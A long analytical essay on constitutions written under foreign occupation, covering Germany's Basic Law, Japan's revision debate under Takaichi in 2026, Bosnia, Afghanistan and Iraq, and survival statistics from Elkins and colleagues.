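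Article 146 still allows Germans to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court treated the article as having legal force, holding that Germany could not enter a European federal state without a new decision by the people. But the article lays down no procedure, and citizens cannot start one themselves. The fact that Germans have not used it shows that no large party wants a new constitution, but it is weaker evidence of how voters would decide if asked.

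### Opinion in eastern and western Germany

Nationally, 81 per cent of respondents told MIDEM in 2024 that the Basic Law had proved itself, but agreement could be much lower in the east. The eastern states, excluding Berlin, have about 15 per cent of the population. If 85 per cent of people elsewhere agreed, the national figure would be 81 per cent even if only 58 per cent of easterners did.

Other surveys find a gap between east and west, although they covered democracy in practice and not the constitution. In 2022, a survey for the federal government's commissioner for eastern Germany found that 59 per cent of westerners and 39 per cent of easterners were satisfied with how democracy worked. In the federal election of February 2025, the far-right Alternative for Germany won about a third of the eastern vote and less than a fifth of the western vote. The party says it supports the Basic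 Law and wants to add Swiss-style referendums, so its voters are not necessarily rejecting the constitution.

The evidence that the route taken in 1990 caused the gap is poor, because easterners also lived through mass unemployment in the 1990s and still have lower wages and wealth. A referendum might have given them a stronger sense that the constitution was theirs, but it would not have prevented the factory closures.

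German politicians, meanwhile, had passed nearly seventy laws amending the Basic Law by the spring of 2025, about half of them since reunification. They have used these laws to give more powers to the European Union, restrict the right of asylum and limit public debt. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag relaxed the debt limit before the newly elected members took their seats, because the parties behind the change would not have had a two-thirds majority on their own in the new Bundestag. These amendments show that elected Germans control the Basic Law, though voters have never decided on any of it directly.

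### Why Japan's constitution is unamended

The text of Japan's constitution has not changed since it took effect. Article 96 requires two-thirds of all members of each house of the Diet to propose an amendment and a majority of votes in a national referendum to approve it. The Diet passed a law on how to hold that referendum only in 2007, and it came fully into force in 2010.

Japan's constitution is short and leaves much to ordinary legislation. Germany has to amend its constitution to rearrange taxes between the federal government and the states, whereas a Japanese government can usually pass a statute or, as with Article 9, reinterpret the constitution. Germany's nearly seventy amendments and Japan's lack of any are therefore a poor measure of how satisfied the two peoples are with their constitutions.

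For decades the left held the third of seats needed to block the LDP from amending the constitution. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe tried to make amendment easier by lowering the two-thirds requirement, but gave up in 2013 after opposition from the public and from some conservative scholars. In 2014 his cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to let Japan help defend an ally under attack in limited circumstances. After the upper-house election of July 2016, parties that favoured some kind of revision held two-thirds of both houses, and in 2017 Abe announced that he wanted an amendment in force by 2020. But the parties wanted different amendments, the LDP's coalition partner Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots, was wary of touching Article 9, and the Diet never voted on a proposal.

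### The position in late 2026

Sanae Takaichi, a long-standing supporter of revision, became prime minister in October 2025 in coalition with the Japan Innovation Party. In February 2026 the LDP won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, six more than two-thirds. This let the party approve an amendment there without a partner, as the political scientist Sakaiya points out in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era* (2026). Only one other LDP leader has won on a similar scale so soon after taking office, according to *｢1強｣の裏で漂流する高市自民党､党の将来像が見えない中で首相は｢実質的最高権力｣を握れるか* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine 東洋経済オンライン. That leader, Ikeda, won in 1960 and chose to leave the constitution alone.

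Takaichi told the LDP's convention in April that she wanted to reach the next one with a proposal "in sight". Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the party has since moved the next convention up to February 2027. The earlier date leaves less time for negotiation.

The obstacle is the upper house, where the coalition lacks even a simple majority. On 27 November an opposition motion there to censure the education minister failed by 120 votes to 124. HeadTopics' *百田氏、関文科相問責決議案に反対投票 消費税減税審議優先のため*, a summary of a Japanese newspaper report, also reports that the government needed the votes of a small right-wing party and some independents. Two-thirds of the 248 members would be 166, or 42 more than voted with the government that day. Some opposition members favour revision, so the gap on a particular amendment could be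 smaller.

The coalition partners also disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep both paragraphs and add an Article 9-2 that mentions the Self-Defense Forces. The JIP would delete the second paragraph, which bars Japan from maintaining armed forces and denies it the right of belligerency, and would establish a national defence force. *日眾院討論自衛隊定位 自民黨：修憲也不會改變最低限度必要武力使用* (洪, 2026) describes a meeting of the lower house's constitutional commission on 19 November. The LDP's Yoshitaka Shindo said there that his party's change would not alter the forces' constitutional position or the rule that they use only minimum necessary force. The JIP's Nobuyuki Baba wanted to replace the purely defensive posture with "active defence". Komeito insisted on keeping both paragraphs. Yuichiro Tamaki of the opposition Democratic Party for the People said the ruling parties had exposed a fundamental split, and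 preferred to discuss upper-house constituencies that combine two prefectures.

An emergency clause might be easier to agree on. It could extend legislators' terms after a disaster or an attack, or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. The parties discussed an outline in the session that ended in July. The JIP wants a committee to draft the articles, but the opposition does not, and the LDP has held back from creating one. *다카이치 개헌 드라이브 난항* (유, 2026) reports that the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a newspaper that has published its own proposals for revision since 1994, judged on 3 November that an early proposal was becoming harder.

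The lower-house commission discussed Article 9 again on 3 December. The LDP and others repeated their calls to write the Self-Defense Forces or a national defence force into it. Kimie Hatano, a Communist, replied that LDP governments were at fault for rearming in violation of Article 9, according to *平和構築の役割果たせ/畑野氏が高市政権批判/衆院憲法審* (2026) in her party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. The Diet session was due to end on 12 December, and the government was focused on cutting consumption tax and shrinking the lower house. The Diet had still not voted on an amendment.

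Opponents have demonstrated outside parliament. About 14,000 people gathered on 3 November, the eightieth anniversary of the constitution's promulgation, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). Organisers counted about 13,000 at a later rally, according to Amar Ujala's *जापान* (2026). Both figures come from Xinhua, a Chinese state agency with little sympathy for Takaichi. Even if both are right, these crowds were far smaller than those of 1960.

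### The case for a constitution by the Japanese

Revisionists have argued since the 1950s that a sovereign people must write its own constitution. Takaichi told her party in April that its basic policy was revision initiated by the Japanese people themselves. In the upper house's commission on 4 November, the LDP's Tsuneo Kitamura called it "extremely abnormal" that nobody had yet consulted the people on whether to revise the constitution.

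This argument is stronger than a complaint about foreign ideas, because a people might like every article of a constitution and still object that others wrote it in their name. By the standard of constituent power, only the people can remedy that.

The LDP's present proposal is an odd remedy, however. The complete draft constitution that the party published in 2012 would at least have replaced the American one, whereas adding an Article 9-2 would leave every existing article in place. If the addition also changes nothing about what the forces may do, as Shindo promises, its main effect would be symbolic. Takaichi has also begun to use a different argument. *高市流「決断のための議論」とは何か* (2026), a critical essay, quotes her September message to a group of conservative legislators, in which she called for the constitution to be updated regularly to suit the times. That argument would apply to any old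 constitution, regardless of who wrote it.

Hiroyuki Konishi of the Constitutional Democratic Party answered Kitamura that the constitution's fundamental principles are universal. This helps to defend its content but does not answer a complaint about who had the right to adopt it. A better reply is that the Japanese have chosen the constitution by keeping it, since they have been free to amend it since 1952 and have repeatedly elected parliaments that did not.

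### Whether keeping the text was a choice

The two-thirds rule weakens that reply. In the upper house, 83 of the 248 members can block any amendment, even if every other legislator and most voters want it. Voters can vote on an amendment only after the Diet proposes it.

Unequal constituencies make it harder still to infer what voters want from what the Diet does. *Japan Timeline for November 2026* (2026) records that on 11 November the Supreme Court found the 2025 upper-house election in a "state of unconstitutionality" because some votes counted about three times as much as others. The overrepresented districts are mostly rural and have usually favoured the LDP, so this distortion has probably helped the revisionists more than hindered them. The lower house also exaggerates the LDP's strength. The party has more than two-thirds of the seats, but its support in four November polls ranged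 from 21.9 to 34.9 per cent.

Whether the two-thirds threshold has blocked a majority depends on the period. Given the *Asahi*'s polls of the 1960s and 1970s, removing it then would probably not have produced an amendment to allow a regular army, at least if a referendum had still been required. From 2016 to 2019 the revisionist parties had enough seats to meet the threshold but could not agree on a text. The threshold still mattered, because it made the LDP depend on reluctant partners. Under a simple majority rule, the LDP could have sent its own proposal to the voters.

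Polls in 2026 gave mixed evidence on whether the upper house was frustrating a majority that wanted constitutional revision. Sakaiya, in *Repensar la Constitución de Japón*, the Spanish version of his essay, reports that 60 per cent supported the LDP's clause on the Self-Defense Forces in a *Yomiuri* poll in March and April. But only 38 per cent told the *Yomiuri* that Article 9 needed revision because interpretation had reached its limits. Another 43 per cent wanted to keep dealing with the article's limits through interpretation, and 12 per cent wanted the government to follow the article strictly. In April, 24 per cent told the broadcaster NHK that constitutional revision should be a priority, while 52 per cent wanted other matters dealt with first. In a survey by the University of Tokyo and the *Asahi*, 1 per cent named the constitution as the most important issue.

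Many voters would apparently accept the LDP's clause in a referendum, but few are asking for it. The amendment threshold may be blocking a change that voters would approve, but there is little sign that the public wants to replace the constitution.

Sakaiya raises a more awkward objection to treating inaction as consent. By 2022, 78 per cent of the public thought the Self-Defense Forces constitutional, so a clause to legalise them seemed unnecessary. People had objected when the government created the forces in 1954, sent them abroad in the 1990s and widened their role in 2014, but each time most of them accepted the policy once it was in place. In 1968 the constitutional scholar Naoki Kobayashi warned that the Japanese might keep the wording of Article 9 while its substance changed. Sakaiya thinks this has happened, and that the article has steadily lost its power to restrain the government.

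If he is right, many Japanese have kept the text partly because it no longer stops the government from doing what they want. Their choice is real, but they have chosen Article 9 as successive cabinets have reinterpreted it. Only the 12 per cent who want strict observance clearly support the text as written. A referendum on Article 9-2 would give voters their first direct say over any part of the constitution. Rejecting the clause would show that they prefer the present wording to that one change, but not whether they would have adopted the other articles.

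## Later attempts in Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq, 1995 to 2026

Five months after American troops took Baghdad, President George W. Bush asked his country to pay for rebuilding Iraq. In his *Address to the Nation on the War on Terror* (2003), he said that "America has done this kind of work before" and recalled how the United States had stood by Japan and Germany while they built representative governments. Bush had rejected nation-building as a candidate. *Occupational Hazards*, published in The National Interest, describes how he came to treat the two postwar occupations as models for Iraq.

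American officials took two practical ideas from the postwar cases. One was that outsiders could provide the constitution. In *Gun Barrel Democracy?* (2004), the historian Stanley Katz cites the political scientist Marina Ottaway, who found that officials had pictured a state-of-the-art text, written largely by experts and given to Iraq after a long occupation. The other was a purge modelled on the denazification of Germany. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator of Iraq, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and then dissolved the army. MacArthur had also purged officials and disbanded Japan's army, but he governed through the country's existing ministries.

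They paid less attention to how long the earlier occupiers had prepared. The U.S. government was training administrators for Japan and Germany by 1943. For Iraq, Katz repeats a staff officer's complaint that his division entered Baghdad with no further orders. Bridoux notes in *Reconstructing Japan* that Bremer knew how different the cases were.

Katz also blames a shortage of troops, but his own figures do not fully support him. Germany had 100 American soldiers for every thousand inhabitants at the end of the war. Two years later it had about ten. Japan had only about five, slightly fewer than Iraq, which had "fewer than six". Afghanistan had 0.2. Japan managed with so few soldiers because hardly anyone there attacked them.

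### Bosnia's constitution in a peace agreement

The United States supervised the writing of Bosnia's constitution in November 1995, when the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia spent three weeks at an American air base near Dayton, Ohio, negotiating an end to the Bosnian war. The war had killed about 100,000 people since 1992. NATO had just bombed the Bosnian Serbs, and Serbia wanted relief from sanctions, so it was hard for anyone to walk out. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs.

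Bosnia's constitution is Annex 4 of the Dayton Agreement. American lawyers drafted it in English, and it took effect when the parties signed the agreement in Paris in December 1995, without a constituent assembly or a referendum. It divides Bosnia into two entities, a Federation of Bosniaks and Croats and the Serb-led Republika Srpska. A Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb share the presidency. Bosnians who belong to none of these groups cannot run for it. A Roma citizen and a Jewish citizen challenged this rule, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was discriminatory.

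Another annex created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. In 1997 the governments supervising the agreement let him impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. High Representatives have since used these powers to choose the country's flag, write its citizenship law and, on one day in 2004, remove about sixty Bosnian Serb officials. The office has held these powers for twenty-nine years, while the Allied High Commission in West Germany gave up comparable reserve powers after six.

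Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, called Christian Schmidt, the High Representative from 2021, a "colonial administrator" and refused to carry out his decisions. A Bosnian court convicted Dodik for this refusal, and in 2025 the election commission ended his mandate. According to European Western Balkans' *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026), the court relied on amendments to the criminal code that Schmidt had imposed. The case gives some support to both sides, because a foreigner wrote the offence but Bosnian institutions enforced it against one of the country's most powerful politicians.

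Schmidt announced in May 2026 that he would leave. His office had been due to close once Bosnia met conditions that the supervising governments set in 2008. Karadza (2026), in *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*, reports that the office said key reforms were still missing and Bosnia had yet to implement rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Schmidt told the UN Security Council that the leaders of Republika Srpska continued to question the country's territorial integrity, according to Aydogan (2026), in *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation*.

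An American diplomat became temporary head of the Office of the High Representative (OHR). Milojević's *Privremeni šef OHR-a kao simbol dubljih podjela Zapada o BiH* quotes experts who saw this as a sign of deeper disagreement among Western governments over the office's purpose. By July both the European Union and the United States wanted to close the office, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that in October the British peer Christopher Geidt proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a fixed deadline.

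The Dayton constitution has lasted more than thirty years, and the war has not resumed. It has always had a foreign enforcer, so no one knows whether it could survive without one. Tanja Topić, an analyst in Republika Srpska's largest city, told European Western Balkans that Bosnia needs a guardian because it moves backwards whenever its politicians decide for themselves. As in Cuba after 1902, having a guardian may be part of the reason the politicians do not compromise.

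### Afghanistan's constitution of 2004

Afghanistan's constitution began with a UN-sponsored agreement that Afghan factions reached in Bonn in December 2001, weeks after American bombing had driven the Taliban from Kabul. The Taliban were not represented at the conference. A commission of nine Afghans wrote a first draft with advice from foreign experts, and a larger commission held public meetings around the country before any draft was public. The American government and the interim president, Hamid Karzai, wanted a strong presidency, and the final draft dropped an earlier plan for a prime minister.

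About 500 delegates debated the draft constitution in Kabul for three weeks at a *loya jirga*, a traditional grand assembly. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, and the UN envoy, Lakhdar Brahimi, brokered the last compromises. On 4 January 2004 the delegates approved the text by standing up, and there was no referendum. The constitution reused much of Afghanistan's own 1964 constitution and barred any law contrary to the beliefs of Islam.

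Observers disagreed early about how much this had achieved. Noah Feldman thought the first *loya jirga*, in 2002, had begun a democratic process. Katz quotes him but doubts this. In his May 2004 lecture, Katz pointed out that Karzai's nickname was "Mayor of Kabul", that warlords ran the provinces and that the Taliban were active in much of the country.

The constitution also failed to settle disputed elections. After the presidential vote in 2014, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, persuaded the two candidates to share power, and they created the post of chief executive, which the constitution did not mention. After the next election, each man held his own inauguration on the same day in March 2020. By then the United States had signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban, negotiated without the Afghan government. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the last American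 soldiers left two weeks later. The Taliban have not restored the 2004 constitution and have ruled by the decrees of their leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada.

In January 1946, days before he told his staff to write a constitution for Japan, MacArthur told visiting Allied officials that one forced on the Japanese by bayonet would last only as long as the bayonets stayed. He was wrong about Japan, but the Afghan constitution did not outlast the foreign armies. It fell because the state lost a war to the Taliban, who had been excluded in 2001, and not simply because foreigners had imposed it, since Afghans wrote most of it. But few people with any power thought the constitutional order worth fighting for once the Americans were leaving. Most of the army and the governors surrendered within about ten days, and the president fled.

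### Iraq's interim law and the constitution of 2005

Bremer arrived in Baghdad in May 2003 with what RAND, an American research institute, calls "plenary powers", much like MacArthur's, but he could not repeat MacArthur's method. That summer Ali al-Sistani, the most senior Shia cleric in Iraq, issued a religious ruling that only Iraqis could write their constitution, and that they must first elect an assembly to do it. Feldman, who advised the occupation on constitutional questions, stresses that Sistani presented democracy as a duty under Islamic law and not as an American idea. Shia were the majority of Iraq's population, and most of them supported him.

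The Americans therefore settled for an interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law. The United States and the UN chose the Iraqi politicians who negotiated it with American advisers and signed it in March 2004. When the occupation formally ended that June, it left close to a hundred new laws, on subjects from bankruptcy to the trial of Saddam Hussein, and a transitional government with no legislature to change them. Feldman writes that the lack of a legislature was deliberate.

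Iraqis elected an assembly in January 2005. Most Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, boycotted the election or were too afraid to vote, and they won only about 17 of the 275 seats. The committee assigned to draft the permanent constitution at first had two Sunni Arabs among its 55 members. Under American pressure it added fifteen more, but in August the Shia and Kurdish party leaders took over the negotiations and largely left the Sunnis out. Elkins and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the American officials present typed up the draft and translated changes from English into Arabic. The Sunni negotiators objected most to a clause that let provinces combine into self-governing regions, because they feared it would leave Sunni areas without oil.

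Under the interim law, the constitution would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces rejected it. The Kurds had asked for this rule to protect themselves, but the Sunni Arabs nearly used it. In the referendum of 15 October 2005, about 79 per cent of voters nationwide approved the text. The no vote was 97 per cent in Anbar and 82 per cent in Salahuddin, but only 55 per cent in Nineveh, about twelve points short of the third two-thirds majority needed to defeat the constitution.

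Three days before the vote, the drafters won over one large Sunni party by adding a promise that the next parliament would review the text and propose amendments. A committee later proposed amendments, but none reached the voters.

Civil war between Sunnis and Shia followed in 2006. Iraq's constitution survived that war, the American withdrawal in 2011, the Islamic State's seizure of a third of the country in 2014, and mass protests in 2019 against the division of government offices by sect. Iraqis have kept electing parliaments, most recently in November 2025, and prime ministers have handed over power. Some former opponents of the constitution came to rely on it. In 2011 the council of Salahuddin, where four in five voters had rejected the constitution, tried to turn the province into a self-governing region under a clause that Sunni politicians had fought. But the government does not reliably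 obey the constitution. The prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, blocked the attempt, although the constitution entitled the province to a referendum on it.

### Tokyo and Baghdad compared

Elkins and colleagues ask why similar American ambitions led to such different results in Japan and Iraq. They attribute most of the difference to the two societies rather than to the occupiers' skill, starting with the state each occupier inherited. Japan's rulers had spent the decades after 1868 building a national administration and teaching people to think of themselves as Japanese. Iraq was a younger state, and a small group of Saddam's relatives and clansmen had held it together by force. This is probably the most important contrast, because a constitution has little effect where officials cannot carry out the law. The Americans widened this gap by dissolving the Iraqi army and dismissing experienced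 officials.

Defeat changed people's beliefs more in Japan than in Iraq. Many Japanese had believed in the emperor's divinity, and when he renounced it he left an ideological vacuum that liberal democracy could fill. Few Iraqis outside Saddam's own following had believed in his rule, so his fall discredited little, and religious movements were ready to take his place. Elkins and colleagues conclude that a society that has completely lost faith in its old regime may be easier to rebuild than one that never believed in it. But they underestimate what religion can contribute to democracy. Christian Democrats, with strong support from the churches, helped to found West Germany's democracy, and in Iraq a cleric insisted on elections.

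Ethnic division matters in their account because constitutions tend to fail sooner in divided countries, though they mention India as an exception. They also warn against treating Japan's unity as natural. If nineteenth-century state-building had gone differently, Japanese people might still have identified mainly with their home regions.

Oil affected what each side stood to lose without an agreement. Japan had no army and few natural resources in 1945, so it depended on the victors. Iraqi factions could hope to live off oil revenue even if they agreed on nothing, and whoever controlled the state would control most of that revenue. The drafters postponed the details of dividing it until after an election that the Shia were sure to win, which gave the Sunnis less reason to accept the bargain. The delay was damaging because it is easier to compromise over money than over religion or national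 identity.

Hiding who had written Japan's constitution served SCAP and spared the Japanese cabinet humiliation, and Elkins and colleagues believe this secrecy allowed the process to go forward. The United States could not have hidden its role in Iraq's interim law, which critics dismissed as an American product as soon as it appeared. But West Germans came to accept their constitution even though they knew about the Allied pressure on it, so secrecy is not always necessary. Japan's secrecy also depended on censorship, which is a poor model for founding a democracy.

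Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions by recording which of 92 rights each one contains and calculating a similarity score for each pair, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Of 63 constitutions in force around 1946, the one closest to Japan's new constitution was the Meiji Constitution it replaced, and the American one came sixth. Iraq's 2005 constitution hardly resembled the American one, which ranked 176th of 191 in similarity to it. The pair scored −0.49, compared with an average of −0.35 for all pairs.

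These figures are good evidence that the Americans did not copy their own constitution into Iraq's. They are weaker evidence of continuity in Japan. The researchers counted a right as present even if the text allowed exceptions, and the Meiji Constitution granted freedom of speech only "within the limits of law". The score also leaves out the largest change of 1946, the transfer of sovereignty from the emperor to the people.

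### Whether a better procedure would have helped

The political theorist Andrew Arato blamed the way the Americans went about it. Writing in 2004 about the interim law, he argued that unelected people can write rules for a new democracy only if they compensate by including every major group, letting the public follow the negotiations, and keeping to the law themselves. In Hungary and South Africa, governments and their opponents had negotiated on roughly these terms and agreed on interim constitutions acceptable to both. Iraq's interim law bound the future elected assembly as tightly as those constitutions had bound theirs, but its drafters had no comparable claim to speak for the country, because the occupiers had picked them and left out important groups.

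Feldman, who had spent most of a year working on that law, conceded much of this. In January 2005 he said that the Americans had chosen people willing to work with them, so Sunnis linked to the Baath party went unrepresented, and that this was partly why the insurgency had grown. He also predicted that if Sunnis were missing from the new assembly, the Shia and Kurds would be tempted to make a constitutional deal in their own interests, which is close to what happened that August.

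But he called the exclusion "by no means the whole story". He thought the original failure was the lack of basic security, which kept candidates from campaigning and parties from meeting. He also thought many Sunni insurgents were fighting to recover a dominance that no democratic constitution could give them. The American political scientists Hendrickson and Tucker go further, arguing that lawlessness, insurgency and a society split into hostile groups followed almost inevitably from the invasion and "had no good solution". They were writing about the occupation as a whole, but if they are right, a fairer drafting committee could not have saved the constitution from the violence.

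Preuss gives a more general reason for doubt, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that democracies cope well with conflicts over who gets more or less, such as disputes about taxes and wages, but badly with either-or conflicts over religion, language or ethnicity. Most of the dispute over West Germany's Basic Law was of the first kind. Iraqis had to settle both kinds at once, and they lacked what Preuss considers the first requirement of any constitution, a state that can control armed groups.

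The timing is also evidence against exclusion as the main cause. The insurgency began in the summer of 2003, before drafting of the interim law had started. Bosnia is another problem for Arato's argument, because representatives of all three warring sides negotiated at Dayton, although in private, and the constitution they accepted still barely works. Japan's cabinet and public had a much smaller role in the first draft of their constitution than Sunnis had in Iraq's. Even so, the late promise of a review won over one Sunni party within days, which suggests that earlier and more serious concessions could have reduced the no vote. Including more Sunnis would probably have produced a better bargain, but it would probably not have prevented the civil war.

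Iraqis wrote far more of their constitution than the Japanese did of theirs. Among the Japanese, West Germans, Bosnians, Afghans and Iraqis, only the Iraqis voted on the text itself, and the result showed how divided they were. Japan's constitution was still more successful than Iraq's, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that authorship makes no difference. Many Iraqis followed Sistani, so a constitution written by Bremer's staff would probably have met resistance from the Shia as well as the Sunnis.

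## What research since 2005 finds about how long imposed constitutions last

Since 2005 political scientists have gone beyond comparing pairs of countries, such as Japan and Iraq, and collected larger sets of cases. Some sets cover constitutions written under occupation, and others cover governments overthrown by foreigners. The results suggest that Japan and West Germany were exceptions. But the data are rough, and several of the longest-lived constitutions in the main list were not imposed by an occupier.

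### The count of occupation constitutions

Elkins and colleagues took from a database about 1,600 military disputes between states that might have involved an occupation, read the history of each, and found 107 occupations in 59 countries since 1816. They compared these with a chronology of every independent state's constitutions, which contained about 800 new ones. Only 26 of the 107 occupations produced a constitution, but some produced several, for a total of 42. Thirty date from the occupation itself and twelve from the three years after it. The Soviet Union was the main occupier in fourteen cases, the United States in nine and France in eight.

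These constitutions had a life expectancy of about thirteen years, compared with about seventeen for all constitutions. Both figures come from a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A plain average would be misleading because some constitutions were still in force when the data ended in 2005. Japan's had lasted 59 years by then. Leaving it out would discard a great success, but counting it as finished in 2005 would be false. A survival model is based on how many of the constitutions in force in a given year ended that year, so Japan's adds 59 years of survival and no ending.

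The simplest estimate assumes that a constitution's risk of ending is the same every year. In the researchers' table, the 42 occupation constitutions had been in force for a total of 642 years, and 36 had ended. The yearly risk, *h*, is 36/642, or about 5.6 per cent. The share still in force after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, which falls to one half after about twelve years, close to the published figure. If half of all constitutions are gone after seventeen years, their yearly risk is about 4 per cent, modestly lower than that of occupation constitutions.

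Constitutions written under occupation appear shorter-lived once the years of foreign protection are left out. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, a shorter 2008 article by Elkins and the same two co-authors, puts their life expectancy without the occupation years at only five years. The longer essay reports that half of the constitutions that outlasted an occupation ended within two years. The table supports this only for a small group of nine constitutions, which outlived the occupation and dated from a calendar year before the one in which it ended. Five of the nine ended within two years.

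Elkins and colleagues take the short lives as a sign that few occupation constitutions become self-enforcing. But most occupied countries have just lost a war, and they find that defeat raises the chance of a new constitution by about half, with or without an occupation. They report that the general pattern holds in their fuller models. A more direct test would compare occupation constitutions with those that other defeated countries wrote for themselves.

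### Errors and omissions in the list

The table omits both West and East Germany, probably because the researchers counted only countries that had been independent before the occupation, and both German states were new in 1949. The shorter article treats the Weimar constitution of 1919 as an occupation constitution, with the United States as the occupier, although an elected German assembly wrote it and American troops held only a small part of the Rhineland. The longer essay's table does not include the Weimar constitution, yet both publications give a total of 42.

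The three-year rule produces other odd entries because it counts a constitution regardless of who wrote it. The table lists France's 1946 constitution as an occupation constitution with Germany as the occupier, although the German army left France in 1944 and French voters approved the constitution after rejecting an earlier draft that same year.

The rule matters most for the successes. Five of the 42 constitutions had lasted fifty years or more.

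| Constitution | Years in force by 2005 | Occupier in the list | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 1870 | 70 (ended 1940) | Bolivia | A Paraguayan convention, during a Brazilian occupation |
| Japan, 1946 | 59 | United States | Mainly American officers |
| Italy, 1947 | 58 | France | An elected Italian assembly |
| Austria, 1955 | 50 | Russia | Austrians, in 1920; Austria restored the text in 1945 |
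| Mexico, 1867 | 50 (ended 1917) | France | Mexicans, in 1857; they restored the text after defeating the French |

Of the long-lived constitutions, only Japan's is clearly the work of an occupier. Paraguay's may be another, but Bolivia's is not, because Bolivia did not fight in the war that led to Paraguay's occupation. Paraguay's constitution lasted seventy years, but it survived a series of coups, so its long life is poor evidence that governments obeyed it. Austria and Mexico returned to constitutions of their own, and France had invaded Mexico partly to replace the republic that the Mexican constitution had set up. Even counting West Germany's, which was only partly imposed, occupiers imposed at most three of the long-lived constitutions.

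Imposed constitutions look slightly less durable once the list is corrected. Removing the French, Italian, Austrian and Mexican texts in question and counting the Basic Law at 56 years leaves 34 endings in a combined 528 years. On the same simple assumption, half the constitutions would be gone after a little over ten years instead of twelve.

Excluding United Nations administrations probably has the opposite effect, making imposed constitutions look shorter-lived. The UN ran Cambodia in 1992 and 1993 and East Timor from 1999 to 2002, and the constitutions both countries adopted at the end are still in force. Elkins and colleagues left them out because many countries took part in the occupation. Cambodia's constitution is a doubtful success, though, since it did not prevent the Supreme Court from dissolving the main opposition party in 2017.

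Deciding when a constitution ends takes judgment. Elkins calls a change an amendment if the drafters follow the old constitution's amendment procedure, and a replacement if they work from scratch. Japan did both in 1946, and Hungary nearly did in 1989, when parliament used its amending power to rewrite the constitution of 1949. The list sensibly counts both changes as replacements. Hungary's rewritten text kept the number of the 1949 act until the end of 2011, so judged by legal form, the country's Stalinist constitution would have lasted 62 years, two decades longer than communist rule.

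### How much occupiers change

In a comparison of 92 rights, Japan's 1946 constitution resembled the Meiji Constitution more than any other. On the same measure, occupied countries' constitutions were only slightly more similar to their occupier's than two constitutions typically are. The 33 pairs of occupied country and occupier with available data had an average similarity score of −0.28, compared with −0.35 for all pairs of constitutions.

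In the shorter article, Elkins and his co-authors used a different test. They listed 112 topics that constitutions have covered, from the choice of the executive to the national motto, and calculated how often two constitutions either both covered a topic or both left it out. The constitutions of occupiers and the countries they occupied agreed on 75 per cent of topics on average, compared with 70 per cent for pairs of countries with no occupation between them. A new occupation constitution agreed with the country's previous one on 80 per cent, almost the same as for constitutional revisions in general. Japan's postwar constitution agreed with the Meiji Constitution on 81 per cent and with the American one on 73 per cent.

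By this test the Meiji Constitution was only the eighth closest of 62, so its first place depended on the measure used. The test also does not compare what constitutions provide on a topic. Both Japanese constitutions deal with the emperor, so they count as agreeing on that topic, even though the Meiji Constitution made him sovereign and the postwar constitution makes him a symbol.

Elkins suggests that occupiers may get more by insisting on a few clauses than by exporting a whole system. His main example is Article 9. Another is Haiti's 1918 constitution, written under American occupation, which made it easier for foreigners to own land when American investors wanted to buy it. West Germany also fits this pattern, because the Allies spent most of their effort on federalism and finance and left much of the rest to the Parliamentary Council.

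### The forecast about Japan and the later work

Elkins and colleagues expected Japan to amend its constitution after the Socialists collapsed, but it has not. This weakens their view that the constitution lasted because the losing side had a stake in it, but does not refute it. They were partly right about the bargain, since the old Socialists would have fought the cabinet's 2014 reinterpretation of Article 9, which changed the practice but not the wording. Their theory would be easier to test if it specified whether the wording or the practice has to last.

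In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton extended the work to constitutions in general and estimated a life expectancy of nineteen years. They found that constitutions last longer when they are inclusive, flexible and specific. Inclusion helps because groups that took part in making a constitution know it better and have more to lose if it falls. Flexibility helps because people who cannot amend a text may have to replace it when circumstances change. Specificity helps because details make the parties bargain harder at the start and make a later breach easier to see.

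The Basic Law does well on all three because two large parties backed it, it has been amended often, and it is detailed. Japan's constitution is short, has never been amended, and was first drafted by a small group of foreigners. It is therefore an exception in the wider study as well, and reinterpretation is the most likely reason its rigidity did so little harm.

Afghanistan's constitution, one of the 42 in the original table, lasted seventeen years. That is longer than the average for its kind, but foreign troops were in the country throughout and it fell as they left. Iraq's, also in the table, has lasted more than twenty years. Only ten of the 42 had lasted that long by 2005, so by endurance alone Iraq's now ranks among the more successful ones, though few Iraqis would describe it that way.

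### Constitutions under Soviet enforcement

The Soviet cases most clearly show that years in force are a poor measure of acceptance. Hungary's constitution of 1949 and Poland's of 1952 each lasted forty years. Of the nine American occupation constitutions in the table, only Japan's lasted longer, and the next longest, Haiti's of 1918, lasted fourteen years. Some of the American constitutions were still new in 2005, but neither Afghanistan's nor Iraq's has come close to forty years since then.

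Hungary's constitution also broke more sharply with the past than any other occupation constitution Elkins measured, agreeing with its predecessor on 62 per cent of topics. Despite its weak local roots, it lasted three times as long as the average because the Soviet Union was willing to send tanks, as it did in 1956. According to the table, it did not outlast the occupation.

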